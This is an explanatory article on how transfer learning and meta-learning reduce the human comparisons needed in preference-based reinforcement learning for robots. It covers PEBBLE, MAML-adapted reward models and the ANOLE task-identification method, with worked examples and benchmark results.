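# Transfer learning and meta-learning for preference-based reinforcement learning: human effort and reliance on source tasks

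## Learning rewards from comparisons, and what an earlier task can supply

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent, such as a robot arm or a simulated animal, from human judgements about which of two behaviours is better. Training usually takes many of these judgements, and people usually have to provide new ones for each new task. Transfer learning and meta-learning reuse what was learned from earlier tasks so that people can make fewer judgements on the next one. Most of the research uses robots, mostly simulated ones.

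In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes a state (for a robot arm, the positions of its joints and of nearby objects), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to maximize the total reward over time.

Reward functions are hard to write. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, give the example of a robot that must open a door. A reward given only when the door is open is easy to write, but it gives the robot very little to learn from. A more helpful reward must combine the angle of the door, the distance to the handle and other such quantities into one number, and agents often find unwanted behaviour that scores well. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, found that a simulated two-legged walker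 could earn the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg. They used 200 human comparisons to train it to walk on both.

Comparisons help because people can often recognise better behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning in 2011. The survey classes it as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider field best known for training language models, though many researchers use the two names interchangeably.

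### The preference-learning loop

PEBBLE became the backbone of many later methods, and its procedure is a good guide to how the standard loop works:

1. The agent explores with no task at all, collecting a small reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this stage the first clips would show random twitching, which nobody can usefully judge.
2. At intervals, the software picks pairs of short behaviour segments and shows each pair to a labeller, who chooses the better one. Each such question is a comparison, or query.
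3. The software fits a neural network, the reward model, to all the choices made so far. The network assigns a reward to any action in any state.
4. The agent trains its policy on those rewards, and the process returns to step 2 with new behaviour to compare.

The rewards attached to old experience go out of date as the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues therefore recompute them after every update, so the agent can keep learning from all its past experience. They also favor queries about pairs for which several copies of the reward model make different predictions, or pairs in which the model predicts that either option is about equally likely to be preferred.

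The labels contain choices and no reward values, so the loop needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Write $\hat r(s,a)$ for the reward that the model assigns to action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(A)$ for the sum of these rewards over segment $A$. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}.$$

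Suppose the rewards add up to 2 over segment $A$ and to 1 over segment $B$. Then $P(A \succ B) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 0.73$. The model expects the labeller to choose $A$ about 73% of the time. Training compares this prediction with the actual choice through the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\,y \log P(A \succ B) - (1-y) \log P(B \succ A),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the labeller chose $A$, 0 if the labeller chose $B$, and 0.5 for a tie. If the choice was $A$, the loss is 0.31. If it was $B$, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the reward model is correspondingly larger. Either way the update raises the summed reward of the chosen segment and lowers that of the other.

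The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums (102 against 101 also gives 0.73), not on how each sum is divided among the steps of a segment. A total of 2 might come from one excellent action or from ten fairly good ones. But the policy normally learns from single steps. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) measured how this mismatch affects success rates in *PAWS*. They fitted a model similar to a reward model, which scores how much better an action is than the usual alternative, and trained policies on its scores. With 500 comparisons per task, policies trained on whole-segment scores succeeded 78% of the time, and policies trained on step-by-step scores succeeded 63% to 67% of the time.

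When labels are few, the reward model also drifts towards extreme confidence about its training pairs, because widening the gap in predicted reward between the chosen and rejected segments always lowers the loss a little more. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proposed treating every label as slightly doubtful. If the target probability is $1-\varepsilon$ instead of 1, the loss is lowest when the gap is $\log((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, or about 2.2 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and training stops widening the gap at that point.

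### How many comparisons a task takes

Counting comparisons fairly requires running the loop many times, which would exhaust any group of volunteers. Most experiments therefore use a scripted labeller, a program that computes each segment's total reward under the true reward function and picks the segment with the higher total. The agent receives only these choices, as it would from a person, and never has access to the reward function itself.

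Researchers usually test these methods on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door, closing a window or pushing a block. The tasks differ in the objects and in what the arm must do with them, and each has variations with different starting and final positions. Some are awkward for preference learning because they happen in stages. Hejna and Sadigh point out that nobody can give feedback on where the arm puts a block until the arm has learned to grasp one.

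In 2021, Lee and colleagues gave their agent up to 10,000 comparisons on the easier Meta-World tasks and up to 50,000 on two harder ones. Later work has used far fewer.

| Work | Meta-World task | Comparisons per task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Drawer Close, Window Open, Door Open, Button Press | 2,500 to 10,000 | On a par with training on the true reward |
| Lee and colleagues, 2021 | Sweep Into, Drawer Open | 25,000 to 50,000 | On a par with training on the true reward |
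| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Window Open | 100 | 65% success |
| Bai and colleagues, 2025 | Sweep Into | 4,000 | 81% success |
| Taranovic and colleagues, 2026 | Average of ten tasks | 50 | 51% success |
| Taranovic and colleagues, 2026 | Average of ten tasks | 500 | 78% success |

The newer results come from making better use of each label, without help from other tasks. When Bai and colleagues removed both their cap on the reward gap and a second correction that curbs over-optimistic value estimates, success on Window Open with the same 100 comparisons fell from 65% to 10%. Comparing a transfer method against the number of labels used in 2021 therefore probably overstates how many labels transfer saves.

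Much of the performance at the lowest comparison budgets came from the recorded training data. Taranovic and colleagues work offline, so the agent learns from a fixed store of recorded behaviour and never acts during training. For each task, the store held equal amounts of behaviour from four policies, ranging from poor to good, and on most tasks the best of the four succeeded more than 90% of the time. Behaviour cloning, which imitates recorded actions, reached 46% in the 50-comparison setting and 57% in the 500-comparison setting. Learning from 50 comparisons improved on cloning by about five percentage points, and learning from 500 improved on it by about 21.

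Scripted budgets also leave out some of the effort a person makes. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) points out that each comparison involves assessing two trajectories, so a budget of 500 means watching 1,000 clips. When Hejna and Sadigh brought in human users, the two clips often looked identical to them in the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most, and the researchers had to add a button for skipping a question. People have nevertheless trained agents this way on small budgets. Lee and colleagues themselves taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons. Taranovic and colleagues recruited ten outside labellers, who each judged 50 pairs on two Meta-World tasks. The resulting policies pressed the button 56% of the time and opened the door 86% of the time, both about 12 points above imitation.

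Labeling effort that is modest for one task becomes large when repeated across many. Comparisons of drawer-opening clips train a reward model for opening drawers, and the next task normally starts with an empty dataset. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still describes collecting labels from scratch for every new task as a bottleneck that limits the method's use on real robots.

### Goals and manners

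The Meta-World comparisons tell the agent what the goal is. For example, a labeller prefers the clip in which the drawer slides further out. The labeller usually knows the goal beforehand (Taranovic and colleagues gave theirs a one-line description of each task). Other comparisons concern the manner in which the robot should do a task that is already settled, such as whether it should work more slowly or more gently.

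*Personalization in Human-Robot Interaction through Preference-based Action Representation Learning* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses Assistive Gym, a simulator in which a robot arm helps a person with everyday needs. In the feeding task, the arm holds a spoon of small balls, which represent food, and has to deliver them to the user's mouth. One reward covers the task itself, and six separate weighted penalties represent the user's preferences, including penalties for keeping the spoon far from the mouth, moving fast, pressing hard and spilling. Changing the weights simulates a different user. The "cautious" user has a weight of 1 on distance and 2 on speed, and the "impatient" user has 2 on distance and 0.5 on speed.

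In an example with invented penalties, two clips show the food arriving safely and differ only in distance and speed. The quick clip has penalties of 2 for distance and 3 for speed, and the slow clip has 4 for distance and 1 for speed. For the cautious user, the weighted penalties total 2 + 6 = 8 for the quick clip and 4 + 2 = 6 for the slow one, so this user prefers the slow clip. For the impatient user, the totals are 5.5 and 8.5, so this user prefers the quick clip. The two users give the same pair opposite labels even though they agree entirely on what the robot is for.

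Such a robot benefits from starting with a policy that can already feed someone, because every comparison can then go towards speed and pressure instead of also having to teach the robot to find the mouth. Wang and colleagues tested a method that starts without such a policy, training a new one for each simulated user from 5,000 comparisons and a rough hand-written reward for approaching the mouth. It succeeded in about 40% of feeding trials, against about 90% for a policy trained in advance on the task reward. The test is somewhat unfair to the method, whose original study used 50,000 comparisons, but relying on that many comparisons is itself a reason to start from a trained policy.

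Now suppose the robot has to learn to scratch an itch on the user's arm. A feeding policy is much less useful here, because it will move the tool to the user's face. Experience with many tasks that have different targets would help more, because the robot could learn what the rewards for such tasks tend to have in common and which few features distinguish them. A handful of comparisons might then be enough to identify the new target.

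The two kinds of comparison are not always easy to separate. Assistive Gym counts distance from the mouth among its preference penalties, although it is clearly related to the task, and walking on two legs could be seen as either part of what "walk" means or a way of doing it. But a method built for one kind of comparison can be close to useless for the other, and published label counts for the two kinds measure different things.

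### What an earlier task can supply

Transfer learning is the general term for using knowledge from one or more source tasks in a target task. Multi-task learning trains one model on several tasks together so that it can learn what they share. Hejna and Sadigh suggest, for instance, that data on opening windows and drawers could help an agent learn a reward for opening doors.

Meta-learning also trains on several tasks, but it optimises for good performance on an unfamiliar task after a small amount of further training. The algorithm MAML, for example, searches for initial network weights that need only a few updates to work well on a new task. Meta-training is the training on source tasks, and adaptation is the later fitting to the target task.

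Fine-tuning is simpler because it just continues training an existing network on new data, and one source task is enough. But ordinary fine-tuning optimizes only the new objective and does nothing to preserve the old skill, which matters a good deal if that skill was, for example, bringing food to a person's mouth.

These terms describe how a method learns but not what it needs from the source tasks, which could be any of five things.

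| Source-task access | What it makes possible | What someone must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Labelling any number of comparisons by program; training a policy | Written a reward and checked that agents do not exploit it |
| Preference labels | Fitting a reward model; inferring labels for a related task | Judged pairs of segments |
| Stored data | Segments to compare; experience to learn from offline | Run a robot or simulation and kept the records |
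| Trained policy | A skill to start from; new recordings on demand | Trained the policy, with a reward or from demonstrations |
| Simulator | Cheap practice and unlimited new behaviour | Modelled the robot and its surroundings |

Some of these can be converted into others. A reward function and a simulator together can produce a policy, and running a policy produces stored data. Hejna and Sadigh note that policies can also replace labels, because on any source task the policy trained for that task should behave better than policies trained for other tasks. Converting in the other direction is harder, as a few hundred labels are not enough to build a simulator.

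The reward function is the most powerful item in the table and the oddest to assume, because people turn to preference learning when they cannot write a good reward. Using a method that needs written rewards for its source tasks means assuming that good rewards could be written for those tasks. That may well be reasonable, since a laboratory might have carefully engineered rewards for ten standard tasks and none for the eleventh. A method that works from labels requires a weaker assumption. For example, the 2026 method of Wang and colleagues requires labelled comparisons on at least one source task and none on the target. The robots can differ in their sensors and joints, provided that the tasks belong to a related family.

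### Four separate costs

Papers emphasize how much human effort the target task takes. The source tasks take additional human effort, but people may have done that work long ago, and several later tasks can reuse it.

Engineering is harder to count. It covers writing rewards, building simulators and fitting sensors; Lee and colleagues mention accelerometers to detect that a door has opened and thermal cameras to detect that a robot has poured a liquid. Benchmarks tend to hide this work because it has already been done. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) builds 2,000 preference pairs for each of three training tasks from clips generated by Meta-World's scripted expert policies, which would not be available in a real kitchen.

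The remaining requirement is computation, which can sometimes replace people. The pre-trained policies in the feeding experiments took 16 million training steps for each task. *PRIMT* (2025) replaces the human labeller with foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks, and allows up to 20,000 pieces of feedback, far more than a person could reasonably be asked to give. One drawback is that this feedback is harder to trust, since a foundation model's choices may not match those of the person the robot is supposed to serve.

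For meta-training on Meta-World, Hejna and Sadigh used ten source tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 labelled comparisons per variation, or 1.5 million labels in all. A program computed every label from a known reward function, so the work was in engineering and not in human labelling. Wang and colleagues (2024) object that meta-training of this kind demands extra human effort, and it would for anyone whose source tasks lack written reward functions. They would have to find people to label the comparisons, or a way to manage with far fewer labels.

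## Meta-learning a reward function that adapts to a new task

Hejna and Sadigh used a very large number of labels on the source tasks so that they would need far fewer on the target task. They trained a reward model with MAML on comparisons from many tasks at once, then fitted it to each new task with a few dozen to a few thousand comparisons.

### How MAML works

MAML judges starting weights by how well they perform after adaptation, not before it. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, designed it for any network that learns by gradient descent, the standard procedure of moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round of meta-training has four steps:

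1. Pick a few source tasks and draw a small set of examples from each.
2. For each task $i$, copy the shared weights $\theta$ and take one gradient step, or a few, on that task's examples. This is the inner update, $\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$, where $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Measure the loss of each adapted copy on fresh examples from its own task.
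4. Change the original weights so as to lower the total of those losses, and discard the copies. This is the outer update, with its own step size $\beta$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

An invented example with a single weight shows how MAML differs from training on all the tasks together. Task A has the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 0$. Task B has the loss $\tfrac{9}{2}(\theta - 1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = 1$ and much steeper. Joint training minimises the sum of the two and settles at 0.9, close to B's optimum. With a step size of $\alpha = 0.1$, one gradient step covers 10% of the distance to A's optimum but 90% of the distance to B's, so MAML settles at 0.1, close to A's optimum. After one step on each task, the total loss is 0.04 for MAML and 0.33 for joint training, although before any adaptation MAML's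 total is higher, at 3.65 against 0.45.

The outer update takes a lot of computation because it requires calculating how a change in the starting point would affect the result of the inner step. Finn and colleagues also tried a simpler version that ignores this dependence. It ran about 33% faster and scored almost the same on an image-classification benchmark, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from computing the gradients at the adapted weights.

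In the simplest experiment, each task was a sine wave with its own height and horizontal shift, and the network had to predict the whole wave from a handful of points. A network trained on all the waves together had seen contradictory answers for the same input, and it overfitted badly when fine-tuned on five points. The meta-trained network recovered the wave from five points. It predicted the whole wave even when all five lay in one half of the range, so its starting weights had captured something that all the tasks share.

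Meta-training produces only the network's starting weights and adds no parts to it. Adaptation can use any number of examples and gradient steps.

### Adapting the reward and leaving the policy to ordinary training

Finn and colleagues also applied MAML directly to policies, and a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" learned to change speed or direction within a few gradient steps. But a policy's gradient depends on behaviour that the current policy produces, so every extra step needs new trials (20 or 40 in these experiments). Each trial was scored with a known reward, which is not available in preference learning.

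Hejna and Sadigh chose to adapt the reward model rather than the policy because training a reward model is an ordinary classification problem, predicting which of two recorded segments a person preferred. The same stored answers can be used for every gradient step. Adapting a policy involves reinforcement learning, which is notoriously unstable to optimise, and they expected it to need more queries.

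The drawback is that the policy still has to learn each target task from scratch by trial and error, with only a better reward to guide it. On the hardest simulated task, the labelling sessions alone spanned roughly 600,000 simulation steps.

The full algorithm keeps much of PEBBLE's loop:

1. Meta-train an ensemble of three reward models on the source comparisons. The loss is the usual Bradley–Terry cross-entropy, with 32 comparisons per task for the inner update and another 32 for the outer one.
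2. Let an untrained policy act in the target task and record what it does.
3. Every few thousand steps, show the labeller a small batch of pairs. The first batch is random. Later batches contain the pairs on which the three models disagree most, as measured by the standard deviation of their predictions. A pair with predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 comes before one with 0.5 from all three.
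4. Reset the reward models to their meta-trained weights and adapt them again, using every target comparison collected so far. Adaptation stops once the models reproduce 95% of the labels. If 40 MAML steps are not enough, ordinary training takes over.
5. Continue training the policy on its past experience, recalculating the rewards with the newest models, and return to step 3.

They left out PEBBLE's opening stage of free exploration, which had helped little on manipulation tasks. A robot arm is unlikely to find the right object by chance and do something informative with it.

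Step 4 resets the reward model to its meta-trained weights so that the old and new comparisons shape it together. MAML prepares that particular set of weights for rapid adaptation, and weights that have already been updated may not adapt as quickly. The early comparisons also come from a clumsy policy. A reward model fitted to them may have learned to reward moving towards the drawer, for example, when it now needs to reward opening the drawer further.

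To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a version called "Init", which starts from the same meta-trained weights but updates them continuously, as PEBBLE does. On the manipulation tasks, Init generally beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method. This is decent evidence that re-adaptation helps. However, Init never resets and also uses an ordinary optimiser instead of MAML's inner updates, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. On a running task, Init did nearly as well as the full method, so the importance of resetting also seems to depend on the task.

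### What went into meta-training

The 25 variations in each of the ten Meta-World task families differed in where the objects started and where they had to end up, giving 250 reward functions in all. For every variation, Hejna and Sadigh recorded 52 episodes with a little random noise added to the actions:

| Episodes per variation | Who controlled the arm |
|---|---|
| 15 | The scripted expert for that variation |
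| 25 | Experts for other variations of the same task |
| 10 | An expert for a different family of task |
| 2 | Random actions |

They then drew each variation's 6,000 pairs at random from these recordings and labelled them with the true reward function. The mixture is sensible because a reward model has to distinguish good behaviour from several kinds of bad behaviour, including competent behaviour aimed at the wrong goal. But the experiment therefore relied on a simulator, 250 correct reward functions and an expert policy for every source task.

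The method itself requires less, since meta-training uses only stored segments and their labels. Hejna and Sadigh suggest several ways to obtain labels without a written reward, such as inferring the reward from an existing policy, but they tested none of them. They also did not test how performance changes with fewer source tasks or fewer labels per task, so their results do not show how many of the 1.5 million labels were necessary.

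All the tasks must also have the same state and action spaces. The physics and the objects can vary, but a reward model trained on one arm's measurements cannot be applied directly to measurements from a robot with different joints.

### Results in simulation

Hejna and Sadigh held out six tasks, deliberately including Sweep Into, Drawer Open and Button Press, the hardest ones from the PEBBLE experiments. A scripted labeller answered the comparisons. They gave their method one-twentieth as many comparisons as they gave PEBBLE.

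| Target task | Meta-trained reward | PEBBLE, large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 10,000 |
| Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |

With these budgets the two methods performed about equally well. The meta-trained version reached success rates near 100% on almost all the tasks, and on every task except Button Press it eventually matched an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the smaller budgets. Halving the meta-trained version's budget again made little difference on Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, so its advantage over PEBBLE on those tasks may be larger than a factor of 20.

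The saving is smaller against newer methods. The method of Bai and colleagues, for example, reached 81% success on Sweep Into with 4,000 comparisons, which is 1.6 times as many as 2,500 and 3.2 times as many as the half budget of 1,250. These ratios are rough because the two experiments had different settings, but they give a better idea of how many comparisons 1.5 million source labels would save today.

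Choosing pairs by disagreement helped noticeably on Drawer Open and a few other tasks, but random pairs did just as well on the rest.

Hejna and Sadigh also tested a task with no final position to reach, in which a simulated cheetah had to run at 1.5 metres per second. They first meta-trained the reward model on ten other speeds between 0.25 and 2.75. It then converged after about 100 comparisons, however the researchers spaced the questions, while PEBBLE was still far behind after 1,000. This is a favourable case for transfer, since the target speed lies in the middle of the training range and the source tasks differ from the target task only in speed. Even so, meta-training used 40,000 labelled comparisons for each speed.

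The same task shows why comparisons can be more useful than examples of success. The researchers gave a competing method 200 example states in which the cheetah was running at the right speed. When the states came from an expert runner, this method learned more slowly than the one using comparisons and performed worse at the end. A new task would also have no expert to supply these states. When the researchers instead used random states and overwrote the speed with the correct value, performance collapsed, because the speed gives almost no information about where the legs should be.

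### Tests on a robot arm

For the physical tests, Hejna and Sadigh used a Franka Panda, a common research arm, on two tasks: moving its hand to a target point and pushing a block to a target position. In both, the robot had to learn the target's location from comparisons. The scripted labeller answered 200 comparisons for reaching and 2,000 for pushing. Hejna and Sadigh trained the policies entirely in simulation, then ran them on the real arm.

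| Task | Counts as success within | Average miss, meta-trained reward | Average miss, PEBBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first target | 2.5 cm | 6.1 cm | 10.5 cm |
| Reach, second target | 2.5 cm | 5.6 cm | 12.9 cm |
| Push, first target | 5 cm | 18.8 cm | 28.0 cm |
| Push, second target | 5 cm | 5.6 cm | 17.3 cm |

The meta-trained reward did better in every test, but its average error never met the researchers' threshold for success. Some of the error must come from the move out of simulation, which affects both methods. The second pushing target was also easier for both, probably because the cameras located the block more accurately on that side of the table. These tests support the claim that the learned behaviour transfers to hardware better than PEBBLE's. They provide little evidence about human labelling on a real robot, since no person answered any of the questions.

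### Tests with people

People did answer the questions in a separate set of simulated experiments. One expert, who knew both preference learning and the benchmarks, trained agents on four tasks:

| Task | Comparisons per policy | Length of session |
|---|---|---|
| Point Mass (move a dot to a hidden goal) | 36 | About 22 minutes |
| Reacher (move a two-jointed arm to a hidden goal) | 48 | About 28 minutes |
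| Window Close | 64 | About 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | About 1 hour |

Each session covered four policies trained side by side, two with each method, and included time spent waiting for the computer. Skipped questions counted towards the budget. The researchers also chose half the Meta-World questions at random to reduce the number of near-identical pairs, and let the policies train for longer between batches.

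The meta-trained reward did better on Point Mass, Reacher and Window Close. PEBBLE failed completely on Window Close.

On the two Meta-World tasks, the expert also skipped fewer questions and made fewer mistakes with the meta-trained reward. Near the end of training on Window Close, one question generated with that reward compared a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's questions still compared slightly different arm positions. The reward model had learned from the source tasks that touching and moving objects tends to be worthwhile, so the agent reached the window sooner and the clips showed differences that a person could see. Tests with a scripted labeller would miss this benefit, because a script can rank two arm positions that differ by a millimetre.

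Three more people, all familiar with robot learning, then joined the expert on Reacher. Each of the four trained one policy per method with 48 comparisons, and all got a better result from the meta-trained reward. Performance stayed reasonably good when a person's choices agreed with the true reward at least 75% of the time, but declined below that level. The 75% figure is rough because it comes from only four people, but it is still worrying because none of them was a novice, and a user with no background in robotics might well make more mistakes. With only 48 answers per task, each mistake also has a large effect.

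### Where the source tasks can mislead

Door Close was the exception in the human tests. The benchmark counts the task as done when the door is shut, even if the arm shuts it by slamming into it. PEBBLE, which had no earlier experience, made good progress, probably because it could use this crude solution. The meta-trained reward encouraged the arm to take hold of the handle first, which is harder. Hejna and Sadigh describe this as over-regularisation, meaning that training on the source tasks kept the reward model too close to a familiar pattern.

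They expect the problem to get worse as the target task becomes less like the source tasks. They think training a reward from scratch would work better than adapting one if the task were unusual enough, but they did not look for the point where this happens. Their targets were all fairly similar to the source tasks, with the same arm handling different household objects or the same body given a new goal. Someone with an unusual task could not know in advance whether the meta-trained weights would help.

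The method can also fail when it has too few source labels. When Wang and colleagues retested it in 2026 with 100 labels on each of three source tasks and another 100 on the target, it performed poorly throughout.

Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) report a different failure in *FLoRA*. When they fine-tuned an entire reward model on a few hundred comparisons about style, it no longer captured the original task. They describe this baseline as akin to Hejna and Sadigh's approach, but their reward model had learned only one task and had no meta-training, so the result is not a test of MAML. Forgetting also matters much less when the robot is moving on to a new goal, because a reward for opening drawers does not need to work for windows, and a copy of the meta-trained weights remains available for the next task.

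### Meta-learned rewards since 2025

Recent work on robots has mostly tried to eliminate comparisons on the target task, usually by describing the task in words. *VITA* (Ziakas and Russo, 2025) keeps MAML's nested updates but uses an inner update that requires no labels. Its model takes a video and a written description of the task and estimates how close the robot is to finishing. At every frame, a small part of the network takes one gradient step on a self-supervised objective, which is to reconstruct one view of the current input from another. Meta-training shapes this objective so that the gradient steps improve the progress estimates.

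The training data were 2,986 expert demonstrations of picking up and placing objects, with each frame labelled by its position in the video. On ten Meta-World tasks, policies trained offline using these estimates did better than policies trained on the simulator's own detailed rewards. Human effort now goes into demonstrations and a sentence of description. A person can no longer correct the method, because the inner update uses no information about which behaviour anyone prefers.

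*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) dropped meta-training and relied on scale, training one reward model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failed attempts. A program built the comparisons, so no person had to judge a pair. It paired better attempts with worse ones, recordings that matched an instruction with recordings of some other task, and normal videos with partly rewound copies. In several kinds of robot-learning experiment, the model led to success rates 2.4 to 4.5 times those of the best alternative. This is probably the strongest challenge to the 2022 method for common manipulation tasks, because a laboratory can download the model and skip the source tasks. The model is less helpful when the goal is hard to put into words, and such goals are one of the main reasons for using comparisons.

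A much smaller dataset can be enough if each label carries more information. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, every comparison comes with a reason for the choice, and the reward model learns to separate the features behind different reasons. The source tasks were pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking and placing it past a wall. Subtracting the effect of the wall from the third task leaves ordinary picking and placing, and the model transferred to this target task with no new comparisons. However, the target was an unusually neat recombination of the three source tasks.

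Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalize and Guide* that meta-learning a reward from demonstrations usually requires running the agent in every source environment. A laboratory may have recordings of robots cleaning many rooms but no practical way to rebuild those rooms. Their method needs only recordings from the source tasks, a few demonstrations of the target task, and practice in the target environment. One part of its reward recognises expert behaviour by comparing it across tasks, and another estimates how many steps the agent has strayed from the expert's path. Average success was 81.2%, about 25 percentage points above the best competing method on each task.

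Work on language models follows Hejna and Sadigh's original method more closely. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) applies MAML to a reward model, with languages in place of robot tasks, and trains the policy in the ordinary way, as they did. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) does the same with individual users as the tasks.

Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, went back to adapting the policy, but without gradient updates to its weights. They pre-trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many tasks. For a new task, it receives a few comparisons as part of its input and uses them to choose actions. This avoids both the repeated rounds of trials that made MAML awkward for policies and the long policy training that Hejna and Sadigh still needed for every target task.

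One version needs the best action for sample states in each source task, which is a demanding requirement. Two others learn from comparisons alone. Across simple choice problems, navigation and continuous control, the transformers performed nearly as well as similar ones that had access to the true rewards. Dong and colleagues argue that the labels normally collected for a single task could instead be divided among many, so that each new task would need only a few. They assume that the new task comes from the same distribution as the source tasks.

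## Identifying a new task from about ten comparisons

Meta-learning can also train a single policy on all the source tasks in advance, so that the method then only needs to identify which task the user wants. The policy takes as input the state and a task embedding, a short vector that specifies which task to perform. On the target task, the policy's weights stay fixed, and the comparisons are used only to find the right vector.

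Searching for an embedding skips the reward learning and policy training that Hejna and Sadigh still needed for each target task. The search can finish after about ten comparisons, but the robot can then only do things that some embedding already produces. Ten answers to two-way questions can distinguish at most $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possibilities, however well someone chooses the questions, so a method that asks so few questions must start with a fairly short list of likely behaviours.

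### Rakelly et al.'s algorithm

*Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) builds on an algorithm that Rakelly and colleagues published in 2019 as PEARL, a name also used by an unrelated method for transferring preference labels. Rakelly et al.'s algorithm trains a policy that takes a task embedding as input, and a second network that infers the embedding from experience. This inference network maps the states, actions and rewards from a few trials to a probability distribution over embeddings. The agent draws an embedding from the distribution, acts on it, and uses the new rewards to narrow the distribution.

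Searching for an embedding is easier than adjusting a whole network because an embedding has very few numbers (five in Ren and colleagues' experiments). But the inference network needs numerical rewards from the target task, and earlier work found that it does badly when those rewards are sparse. A comparison provides even less information, since it is a single choice between two whole segments.

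### Searching a pool of candidates

Ren and colleagues removed the inference network. Their method, ANOLE (Adaptation with Noisy OracLE, where the oracle is whoever answers the questions), gives each source task its own trainable embedding, stored as a central point and a spread around it. It also trains a preference predictor on comparisons from the source tasks. The predictor is a Bradley–Terry reward model that takes the embedding as an extra input, so it can predict which of two segments someone with a particular task in mind would prefer.

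Adaptation then takes four steps:

1. Draw a pool of candidate embeddings from the regions around the source tasks' embeddings.
2. Choose two recorded segments and ask the labeller which is better.
3. Give the preference predictor each candidate in turn. If its prediction differs from the labeller's answer, add one to that candidate's count of mismatches.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the questions run out, then run the policy with the candidate that has the fewest mismatches.

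Suppose the task is to run in some unknown direction, and the labeller prefers a clip of the robot heading east to one of it heading west. That preference is evidence against every direction in the western half of the circle. Comparing a clip heading north with one heading south would then divide the eastern half.

The segments come from stored experience, so the robot doesn't have to practise the target task between questions. Ren and colleagues draw candidates only from around the source tasks, which keeps the policy to embeddings it has trained on. They did this to avoid unpredictable behaviour from unfamiliar embeddings, but it also rules out any target far from the source tasks.

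If every answer were correct, ANOLE could discard each candidate at its first mismatch and halve the pool with every question. With this rule, however, one wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right candidate.

### A guessing game with lies

Mathematicians have studied this difficulty since the 1960s as the Rényi–Ulam game. One player thinks of an item from a known list, and the other tries to identify it through yes-or-no questions, knowing that some answers may be false. In the usual version, each question asks whether the item belongs to some subset of the list. A comparison of two clips is equivalent to such a question once the preference predictor has divided the candidates by which clip each one ranks higher.

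Elwyn Berlekamp introduced a way to measure progress in such a game in 1968. Let $K$ be the total number of questions, $k$ the number already answered, $K_E$ the number of wrong answers to allow for, and $E_k(z)$ the number of mismatches for candidate $z$ so far. The volume of that candidate is

$$v_k(z) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{K_E - E_k(z)} \binom{K-k}{\ell},$$

or zero if the candidate has already used up more than its allowance. The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $\ell$ of the remaining answers will be wrong. The volume is therefore the number of ways the rest of the game could go if $z$ were the right candidate. Berlekamp's volume for the whole pool is the sum over all candidates.

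Ren and colleagues used 10 questions and allowed for 2 errors. Before the first question, each candidate has a volume of $1 + 10 + 45 = 56$. After four answers, with six still to come, the volumes are as follows.

| Mismatches so far | Volume |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + 6 + 15 = 22 |
| 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 or more | 0 |

A candidate with one mismatch stays in the running, but it has less than a third of the weight of a candidate with none.

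Every question splits the total volume into two parts, one for each possible answer, that add up to the old total. On the first question, a candidate keeps a volume of $1 + 9 + 36 = 46$ if the answer agrees with its prediction and $1 + 9 = 10$ if the answer contradicts it, and $46 + 10 = 56$. Since the sum is fixed, the best question makes the two parts as equal as possible. ANOLE draws 100 random pairs of segments and picks the pair for which the larger part is smallest.

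Ren and colleagues' printed definition of the volume uses the number of mismatches before the latest answer, $E_{k-1}(z)$, where the formula above has $E_k(z)$. This must be a misprint. With the earlier count, the latest answer would not affect the volume, and both parts of the first split would be 46, adding up to 92 instead of 56. The proof in the paper's appendix uses $E_k(z)$.

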